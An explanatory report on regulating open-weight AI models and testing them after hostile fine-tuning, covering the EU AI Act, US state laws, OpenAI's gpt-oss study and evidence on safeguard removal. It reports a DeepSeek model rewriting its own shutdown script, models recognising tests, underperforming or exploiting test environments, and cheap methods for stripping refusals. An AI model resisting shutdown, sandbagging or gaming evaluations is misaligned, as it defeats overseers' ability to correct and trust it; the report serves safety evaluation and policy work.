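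Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, when the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

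A company that further trains an existing model becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. GLM-5's base model took an estimated 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of which is about 2.3 × 10²⁴. A company that trained it further with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore become the provider of the new model. Compute already spent on the reused weights also counts towards the new model's total, which would reach 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the 10²⁵ threshold. The company would then have to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model, although Z.ai's original base model was below the threshold.

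The rule is nearly useless against someone who strips out safeguards. Take Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A third of that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. Fine-tuning all its weights on 100 million tokens of forbidden answers, a generous amount, would take:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is about 1/50,000 of what the criterion requires. The Commission could still argue that removing the safeguards significantly changed the systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only indicative. It would also have to find the person responsible, who may have uploaded the altered model under a pseudonym. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the criterion and that it wrote the rule mainly for the future.

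The guidelines justify the one-third limit on the grounds that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This suggests that the developer can be expected to foresee the effects of smaller ones. Stripping safeguards is cheap, common and easy to predict, and many downloaders will not use the model with its safeguards intact. The original developer should therefore also assess the model with them removed.

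A developer can also avoid being treated as the model's provider by clearly excluding the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product sold there, that company becomes the provider instead. The developer of a closed model can enforce the exclusion by refusing European customers, but for an open-weight model the exclusion may be little more than a sentence in the licence.

### Enforcement since August 2026

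The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market by 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission can now demand information, test models, require safety measures, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with developers as the first choice, with these formal powers held in reserve.

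*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and the same access that employees have. The Commission can also tell the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. When it hires outside experts, it must look at their business ties with the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

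The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, so the office is already treating some models as such. Models above the compute threshold enter this class automatically, without a designation.

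Neither the Commission's announcement of the start of enforcement nor its explanation of the new powers mentions any designation under Annex XIII. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade-secret protection. A complete list would show whether any model has been designated, and people who download a model could use it to check whether the developer has these duties.

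The first big test of the new powers concerns closed models. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who told journalists in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A recall would be impossible in practice for a model whose weights have been published.

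These incidents have exposed uncertainty about whether the Act covers models before release, which also matters for open weights. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Uuk (2026) relays in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* a New York Times finding that this exclusion made it unclear how the Act applied to the Hugging Face breach. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models a company never releases. The Commission's guidelines support this in some cases, such as when a company uses a model internally for work that is essential to a service it sells.

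A model intended for publication is a clearer case than a purely experimental one. Article 52 requires notice once the developer knows that the model will meet the requirement, which may happen before training is complete, according to the guidelines. The guidelines also treat the whole of development as part of the model's life. But they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the law. A developer could argue that it had no duty to mitigate anything until release, which is too late for open weights because they cannot be recalled.

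The AI Office also has limited capacity. Its safety unit has only about 40 people, according to the same New York Times report. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is not at the level he would like. The rules also lack detail. As of October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission had not requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models. Developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice instead, but doing so does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a formal standard would.

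### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers directly, mainly on the basis of training compute and revenue, and have no procedure like the EU's for designating a model. Their laws rely on published safety plans and incident reports.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. Every covered developer must publish a report on a new model before or when deploying it.

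The California law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, as developers do when they release open weights. It also requires the framework to cover security for "unreleased" weights. The legislature evidently expected developers to publish some models and left them free to do so.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter and would have banned the deployment of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When the governor and legislature agreed on amendments, they dropped that ban, which would have been the closest provision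 in these three laws to a limit on publishing weights.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that development is also a trigger under the Illinois law, although the main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin at deployment.

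| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Notice to government during training | Yes | No | No | No |
| Main public safety document | None required by the Act itself | Framework and model report | Framework | Framework |
| Independent audit | Commission can order an evaluation | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
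| Permission needed to publish weights | No | No | No | No |

The annual audit is the most useful addition for open weights, because an outsider checks whether the company follows its own plan. But it may come months after a release. The compute and revenue thresholds also exclude many developers of open-weight models. A small company could publish a dangerous model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and have no duties under any of the three laws.

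### Federal review and export controls

No federal statute requires a developer to show the US government a model before publishing its weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order came closest, by requiring developers to report on the training and safety testing of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and on who held the weights. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Federal testers can now examine a model before release only under a voluntary agreement with its developer. After release, they can download an open-weight model like anyone else.

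Export controls have come closer to regulating the weights themselves. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The framework did not cover published weights, so a company that might have needed a licence to copy a model to a data centre abroad could have published the same model without one.

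There were two reasons for this odd result. US export rules generally don't apply to software and technology that anyone can obtain freely, and posting something on a public website is enough to qualify. The department also judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks at the time. It exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one as well, because a foreign buyer could download the better model. In May 2025, the department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it.

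The first reason has an exception. The same export rules still control certain computer files that let a machine produce gun parts, even after someone posts them online. The department could try to write a similar exception for dangerous weights, but it would have to apply before the first upload to do much good, and it would probably face a challenge on free-speech grounds. It also would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model it had trained in China.

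### Notice without approval

The EU procedure gives regulators advance notice that a powerful model is coming, which they badly need. But after sending the notice, a developer can finish training, assess the risk itself, decide it is acceptable and publish the weights without waiting for a reply. Signatories of the Code of Practice also promise to send the AI Office a safety report by the time of release, though the Code lets some of them deliver the full version up to 15 working days later. That delay is tolerable for a closed model, but the full report on an open-weight model could arrive after thousands of people have copied the weights.

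Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The implementing regulation also lets it order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. These measures are the strongest tool available for open weights because the Commission can use them before opening formal proceedings, which would be far too slow. The developer gets at least 21 days just to answer preliminary findings.

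An interim order still depends on the Commission noticing the problem in time. A developer that has given notice, tested its model and documented its reasoning has not obviously broken any rule, so officials would have to show that its assessment or safeguards were inadequate. They would need access to the model, staff to test it and the planned release date, which the guidelines do not tell developers to include in their notice.

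Requiring approval for every model in the class would close this gap, but the AI Office has about 40 people in its safety unit, so a long queue would probably form, and most of the models in it would be harmless. The Office would also have to base its decisions on the weak evidence that tests currently provide. A short compulsory waiting period for open weights would be more modest. The developer would submit its safety report and a copy of the model, say, 30 days before publication, and could go ahead unless the Commission objected. Closed models would not need the same delay, because the Commission can still order changes to them after release.

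## Testing a model after hostile fine-tuning

A safety report given to a regulator before release is only as reliable as its tests, and most tests measure a model as its developer ships it. An attacker can retrain an open-weight model, so the assessor also needs to know what the model could do after retraining.

### Why ordinary tests give a lower bound

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, on long-form questions about creating biological threats. The version meant for release scored about 0% because it refused to answer, and anyone who saw only that score might have thought the model knew nothing about the subject. After the researchers trained away the refusals and trained it further in biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%.

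Let *s*(*m*) be a model's score on a dangerous task after someone makes modification *m*, and let *B* be the most that an attacker can spend. The assessor wants to know:

worst case = the highest *s*(*m*) among all modifications that cost no more than *B*

An attacker can use a released model without modifying it, so the shipped model's score cannot be higher than the worst-case score, though it can be much lower. Testers who retrain the model themselves usually get closer to the worst case. Strictly speaking, their results provide a better lower bound, not the "tighter upper bounds" that Tse and colleagues describe, because someone else may find a modification that works better. A developer's failure to make its own model dangerous is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that nobody else could succeed.

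Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. For earlier open-weight releases, Google and Meta estimated harm by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. Casper and colleagues also warn that without common adversarial fine-tuning tests, developers can do well on evaluations by adding superficial safeguards.

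### OpenAI plays the attacker

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they called malicious fine-tuning, and then compared it with other models. They wanted to know whether the model would advance what people could already do in these fields, and how much further an outsider could push it after release.

OpenAI's internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, define a "High" level of capability. In biology, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful extra help that lets them create a known biological threat. The framework also tracks AI self-improvement, but the researchers left this out because gpt-oss was far from High in that area and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

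OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do extensive additional post-training. To simulate the attacker, the researchers used the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, then trained it further in each field. They published only an outline of the method and did not release the altered weights.

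The comparison models were three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both fields, so a score below o3's would suggest that the altered gpt-oss was also below High.

### Biology

The researchers used four main biology tests. Most were harmless stand-ins for steps that someone making a weapon would find difficult. The expert scores come from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

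| Test | Expert mark | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Level with all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on and obscure knowledge | 80% | Below | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
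| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The study found that gpt-oss beat o3 on only one test, and that result is fragile because it came from a near-final version of gpt-oss. In the model card's results for the release version, o3 scored higher on that test as well.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, provided four more tests. On average, the altered model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In its wider assessment, which included manual attempts to draw out harmful help, SecureBio rated the model below o3 in reliability and depth.

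Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what open-weight models could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier. If anything, their comparison overstates the increase, because they retrained gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models, and most results for those models came from tests without web browsing.

Some of the gaps are also small compared with the noise. The test on unpublished protocols has 52 questions. If a model answers each one once and gets 36% right, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way. Running the test repeatedly and comparing models on the same questions narrows the margin, but a difference of a point or two still means very little.

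### Cybersecurity

The altered model improved much less at hacking. The researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles where the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. On those, the altered model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and OpenAI puts it 3 percentage points below o3. In five simulated networks, where a model has to combine several steps into a complete attack, every model scored zero unless it had hints.

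Removing refusals and adding a browser had produced most of the gains in biology, but neither helped on the hacking tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused them, and the altered model left its browser unused 74% of the time. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how much this helps, the researchers fitted a curve:

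share solved within *k* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one try, and α reflects how much each new try repeats the mistakes of earlier ones. If α is 1, the tries are independent, and a model with a 10% chance per try would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once after about 13 tries. If α is 0.5, it would need about 173. For the altered gpt-oss on professional challenges, the estimate was 367 tries.

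Making that many attempts on a live system might well alert its owner, but someone looking for flaws in a private copy of the software doesn't run that risk.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models), SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked most urgent. For example, it added training data on finding errors in lab protocols and replaced a faulty version of the published-protocol test that had made models look better than they were.

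METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. It was particularly interested in the published-protocol test because o3 had already beaten the expert mark on the other three biology tests OpenAI was using, so that test could strongly influence whether a model counted as High.

OpenAI gave METR a narrow job. It would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR's reviewers initially saw a draft of the paper, a description of the training data and results from an altered version of a different model, o4-mini. They worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's public account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to changes between the draft and the published paper, though METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

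METR's main remaining concern was how OpenAI defined High. OpenAI told METR it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they can't check how close either model came to the thresholds.

### The release and what followed

OpenAI had postponed the release in July 2025 to do more safety testing. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after this training. The company published the weights on 5 August. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision, along with threat models and available safeguards.

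*Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) notes that people have since published hundreds of versions with the refusals removed. This is consistent with the study, which assumed that the refusals would be removed. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

Özcan and colleagues also criticise OpenAI's approach because it relies on a changeable standard set by the company's own framework and has no external oversight. The last point needs some qualification because the outside reviewers improved the tests, though none of them could have stopped the release.

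### How strong an attacker?

OpenAI imagined an attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, according to OpenAI. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost $4.2 million, so such an attacker might have been able to pay for the computing to train the model from scratch. Expertise would be the bigger obstacle, because very few criminals have anything like OpenAI's training system or the people who run it.

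In other respects, the simulated attack was weaker than a real one might be. The training dataset was small and had gaps, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools around the model were simple, and the researchers did not try further pre-training, which might have given the model new knowledge. OpenAI was also working towards a release date, whereas attackers can keep trying for years.

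Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four groups:

- ordinary users, who don't change the weights and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine
- professional teams, who can retrain all the weights and build systems around the model
- well-resourced actors, whose expertise, data and computing power are comparable to a developer's

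OpenAI's hypothetical attacker falls somewhere between the last two. Amateurs can download models that a professional team has fine-tuned, so testing what amateurs can do by themselves gives little reassurance about what they will end up with.

The study also excluded some stronger actors. One example, from METR, is a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the result. Others could misuse the retrained model even if the start-up means no harm. In cybersecurity, OpenAI expects most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations. Some of these attackers are governments, which could spend much more than the study assumed.

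### Improvements after the test

Even a very good test is limited to the methods available at the time. The altered gpt-oss failed at hacking largely because it managed its time badly and struggled with its tools. AI developers have strong commercial reasons to fix these general weaknesses, and their techniques can often be applied to older models too.

Post-training can also improve a model much more than the study suggests. It raised the ExploitBench score of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 30 points above that of GLM-5.2, although OpenAI's extra training on hacking puzzles made hardly any difference to gpt-oss. Z.ai had far more experience with its own model than an attacker would, and probably put in much more work, so an outsider might not have achieved the same improvement. Still, if a developer had tested GLM-5.2 and allowed ten points for future progress, that margin would have been far too small.

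Casper and colleagues call this kind of unused potential a "capability overhang" and say that researchers do not understand it well for open-weight models. Most tampering tests focus on fine-tuning, but people can also combine models, compress them or edit parts of them, and a safeguard that withstands one of these changes may fail against another. Testing every combination of changes would take too much computing power. Two recent toolkits let testers run a range of changes, but neither covers all of them.

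Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests whenever the developer makes a material change to the training, tools, agent abilities or form of release. This is sensible for the next version, but a new test comes too late for weights that are already public. The developer therefore needs to leave some margin for later improvements when it first decides whether to release the weights.

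### Harms the study left out

Of the four areas of harm that assessors usually consider, the study covered cyberattacks and part of chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI treats chemistry and biology as one category, but nearly all the reported scores are for biology. The study did not test large-scale manipulation or loss of control.

This was a reasonable use of limited time, since gpt-oss was strongest in biology. But a result below High in two fields is weak evidence about a third. For instance, a model with mediocre lab knowledge could be very persuasive, and fine-tuning it for propaganda would require different data and skills.

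The biology tests also measure the model alone. Wallace and colleagues did not test whether a novice could use the altered model to complete lab work that would otherwise be beyond them. High scores on written questions may exaggerate how much the model would help someone in the lab. Low scores are more informative, because a model that can't find the mistake in a protocol is unlikely to help a novice fix it.

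### When the reference model is out of date

OpenAI's argument depends on the altered gpt-oss being generally less capable than o3, and on o3 being below the High threshold. But o3 was close to that threshold in biology, and OpenAI had not published the threshold.

It is also debatable whether the same threshold should apply to open and closed models. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability, because more people can alter it and nobody controls how they use it. OpenAI could reply that it judged o3 on what the model could do, regardless of any filters. That would support using the same threshold, but a mistake about o3 would have been easier to correct than one about gpt-oss.

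This chain of reasoning gets harder to use as models improve. A strong open-weight model today would probably beat o3 on most of these tests. That would not prove it dangerous, but the comparison with o3 would no longer be reassuring. If the developer chose a newer closed model as its reference, that model might itself be above the High threshold. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, before gpt-oss came out. From then on, being weaker than the best closed model no longer showed that a model was below High.

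OpenAI began the study with DeepSeek R1 as its main open-weight reference, but Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through. Adding them to the comparison made gpt-oss look like less of an advance, although the altered model's own abilities had not changed. Fixed thresholds tied to tasks that people care about would be more stable than a comparison with other models, and publishing them before the test would make them harder to adjust afterwards.

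### Full-access audits

A reviewer who only reads a developer's method cannot discover what a different method would have found. A full-access audit gives outsiders the weights, so they can examine the model's internal states, retrain it themselves and test the result. The UK AI Security Institute considers such audits one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk, along with careful selection of training data. It also calls testing after adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step for open-weight releases.

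METR's review of gpt-oss was much more limited than this. SecureBio did test the altered model, but OpenAI had altered it itself, in an attempt to make it dangerous. If OpenAI had overlooked a more effective method, SecureBio would have had little chance to notice.

Developers usually have good reason to worry about giving outsiders their weights, because a leak could destroy the value of a closed model. The worry is weaker when the developer plans to publish the weights a month later, but a leak would still be serious if the audit showed that the model should stay private. Auditors could reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises or on secure machines.

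The testers' limited skill may be a bigger problem than secrecy. An auditor with a modest budget and a basic training system might fail to make a model dangerous where a better-equipped attacker would succeed. An audit should therefore state how much computing power, time and specialist data the testers had. Ideally, the testers should also repeat the test with several budgets and report how the scores change. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, the worst-case score is probably higher than any the auditors measured.

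### Testing with the provider's filters switched off

A simpler test removes the safeguards on the developer's servers and leaves the weights unchanged. This shows what people get when they download a model and run it without adding their own filters. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested a DeepSeek model both ways across five areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control.

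In one set of tests, the model could interfere with a script that would shut it down. It rewrote the script in 40% of relevant cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. Someone who downloads the bare model is therefore using a product that behaves quite differently from DeepSeek's guarded service.

| What the testers change | Whose situation it resembles | Example |
|---|---|---|
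| Nothing | A customer using the guarded service | DeepSeek model: 12% rewrote the shutdown script |
| They switch off the provider's filters | Someone running the downloaded model as it is | DeepSeek model: 40% |
| They also retrain the weights | An attacker, or someone using an attacker's version | OpenAI's gpt-oss study |

Concordia AI also attacked the model with jailbreaks that adapted to its responses. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Adding guardrail filters improved resistance to these attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Someone who downloads the model can leave these filters out, which would remove the most protection in biology.

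Overall, though, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It could help users find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It also showed limited ability to copy or improve itself. This makes the shutdown result less alarming, because a model that resists shutdown is a much bigger threat if it can also keep running elsewhere.

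The gap of 28 percentage points between the guarded and unguarded model in the shutdown test is at least some evidence that open release could make loss of control more likely, although it comes from one model and one kind of test. Tse and colleagues, several of them from Concordia AI, had earlier seen no substantial evidence of this.

DeepSeek commissioned the assessment but agreed the fee in advance and had no say over the findings. Concordia AI tested the model through an API and did not retrain it, so the 40% figure applies to the unaltered model and is not a worst case. The model had been available since 13 August, according to the it-daily article *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*. The report came out in late November, too late to inform that release, though it could inform DeepSeek's next one. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has since promised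 to test models without guardrails before publishing their weights.

### Models that recognise tests

Another weakness of the shutdown figures is that, as Concordia AI found, the model often recognised that it was being tested. This happened particularly on standard benchmarks for shutdown resistance and for harmful behaviour by agents, and Concordia AI urges caution about those results. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) also reported that a Chinese AI-safety group had found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable shutdown software, but that test was of the same kind and may have the same problem.

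The error could go either way. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, so 40% could be too low. Or it might treat the shutdown script as part of a puzzle and rewrite it because that looks like the solution, which would make 40% too high. The gap between 40% and 12% is somewhat more reliable than either number if the model recognised the test about equally often in both conditions.

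Capability tests have a related problem, because a model could score below its true ability. Fine-tuning that rewards correct answers tends to bring out abilities the model was not showing, whether it had been refusing, deliberately underperforming or making little effort. This only works for tasks where testers can check the answers and have enough examples to train on.

Fine-tuning is much less useful for finding out how a model tends to behave when left alone, because the training changes the tendency being measured. Testers instead need realistic situations and records of what the model did and why. Concordia AI searched its test logs for signs that the model had recognised the test, refused a task meant to measure ability, or found an unintended shortcut. It saw some tendency in the model to look up answers or exploit holes in the test environment. OpenAI had tried to prevent this in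 the gpt-oss study by blocking websites that contained solutions. Shortcuts can inflate a model's score and unnoticed refusals lower it, so testers have to read at least some of the logs before they can trust the result.

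## How quickly released weights are altered for harm

Tests before release estimate what a hostile user could do with a model. Many open-weight models have been public for months or years, so there is also a record of what people have done with them. People often misread this record by conflating three things: removing a model's refusals, giving it harmful abilities it lacked, and using it to hurt someone. Removing refusals is routine and takes few resources. Adding serious ability takes far more, and the evidence of actual harm is patchy outside sexual deepfakes.

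### The price of removing refusals

Researchers have known since 2023 that safety training is easy to remove. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, were enough to make it answer nearly any harmful request. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) describes how Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals from an open-weight Meta model for under $200. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that refusals can be removed without any training.

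*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) then measured the effect across two model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. In April 2026, researchers from Brown University, the Anthropic Fellows Program and other institutions tried it on Kimi K2.5, a much larger model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The article *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports their results.

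| Year | Study | Model | Training examples | Cost | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | 10 | Under $0.20 | – | Answered nearly any harmful request |
| 2023 | Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | – | Under $200 | – | Refused about 1% of harmful requests |
| 2024 | Arditi and colleagues | Several open-weight chat models | None | – | – | Mostly stopped refusing |
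| 2025 | Dombrowski and colleagues | Llama 3 family, 1 to 405 billion weights | 51 | – | – | Compliance rose from under 5%, in most models, to as much as 95% |
| 2026 | Evaluation of Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | – | Under $500 | About 10 hours | Refusals fell from 100% to 5% |

These studies used different methods and different sets of harmful requests, so the table doesn't show a trend in price. But the price has stayed very low. Kimi K2.5 has roughly a trillion weights, about 14 times as many as the Llama model of 2023, and an expert still needed less than $500 of computing to alter it. A review by Casper and colleagues found that fine-tuning consistently undoes standard safety training within dozens of steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). They estimate that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

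Removing a model's refusals can also make it less capable. In tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, models that had lost their refusals through fine-tuning usually scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on harmless trivia questions. This loss is not a reliable barrier to misuse, because it was smaller in larger models and the technique that needs no training caused hardly any.

Some models also have fewer safeguards to remove. Kimi K2.5 refused every request on the standard harm benchmarks, but it refused far fewer requests about chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons than GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did. Forkast reports that Kimi K3, the successor to K2.5, helped testers with offensive hacking "without pushback" before anyone had altered it. Counting altered copies of such a model would miss most of the problem.

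### One altered copy is enough

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. This is true, but it offers little protection, because they can download a version that somebody else has altered. Suppose that each of *n* people who download a model has a small chance *p* of stripping its refusals and posting the result:

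chance of at least one public altered copy = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in a million and 3 million people download the model, the chance is about 95%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was downloaded more than 3 million times every month, though many of those were surely repeat downloads by the same people or programs. With 300,000 people, the chance is still 26%. One in a million is also probably far too low a value of *p* for a popular model.

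By this formula, discouraging most users achieves little. If a licence or a warning deterred half of the people who would have altered the model, the chance that at least one of 3 million downloaders alters it would fall only from 95% to 78%.

Once someone has posted an altered version, other people repackage it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, reports 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safety behaviour and 8,164 compressed copies, or 2.4 for each original. Compression stores each weight less precisely, which shrinks the file so that a model can run on a laptop or a gaming PC.

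The people who alter models and the people who redistribute them are mostly different, and only 24% of producers did both. The busiest redistributor takes public requests for models to convert. Others made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 altered models, so most users wouldn't notice if that producer deleted the originals.

Taking down the copies might work better, because three accounts made 52% of them. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies it posted. 10a Labs argues that such removals barely reduce supply because other copies persist elsewhere. This is very likely true of the popular models, but the study did not check how many of those 936 models people could still get.

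### How soon after release

The exact delay between a model's release and the first copy altered for harm is poorly documented, even for prominent models of 2026. The nearest dated case is GLM-5.3. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* reports that compressed versions were available from 28 August, the day Z.ai published the weights. Those versions were not stripped of their refusals, so they show only how quickly people can process and repost a model of that size. Forkast infers from earlier research that users can strip the remaining safeguards from Kimi K3, whose weights came out on 27 July, but does not identify a copy in which someone has done so.

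Indirect evidence suggests that models are altered for harm soon after their weights are released. 10a Labs tracked one account that altered models from 72 families in 79 days, or nearly one family a day. The account used a free tool, released in late 2025, that reduced the work to a single command. Before then, a person needed to understand how a model works internally and write some code.

The tool greatly increased output. Producers posted about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before it appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. More than 40% of the originals in the study date from those four and a half months. The number of producers also grew, from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

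The tool accounts for only part of this growth. It produced a little over half of the new models, but about 155 a month were made in other ways, still well above 89. Some of the tool's users would also have managed without it. Even so, a developer who judges the risk of a release by how hard it was to alter models in 2024 will misjudge it.

Producers mostly alter popular models. Models built on Chinese originals made up 1% of new altered repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mainly because Alibaba's Qwen models had become widely used. Since then, the share has stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes this more to availability than to preference. Producers are therefore likely to alter a popular release early, but may not alter an obscure one for some time.

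It would matter whether the first copy with its safeguards removed appears after three hours or three weeks mainly to a developer who planned to monitor the first few days after release and then fix any problems it found. The evidence is discouraging for that plan.

### A gap that widens with size

Refusals hide more in a large model than in a small one. Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them the "safety gap". They estimate it using a simple product:

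effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests the model answers. The researchers used another language model to help write 283 such requests about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. They multiplied the two scores because no public test combines realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing one would be dangerous.

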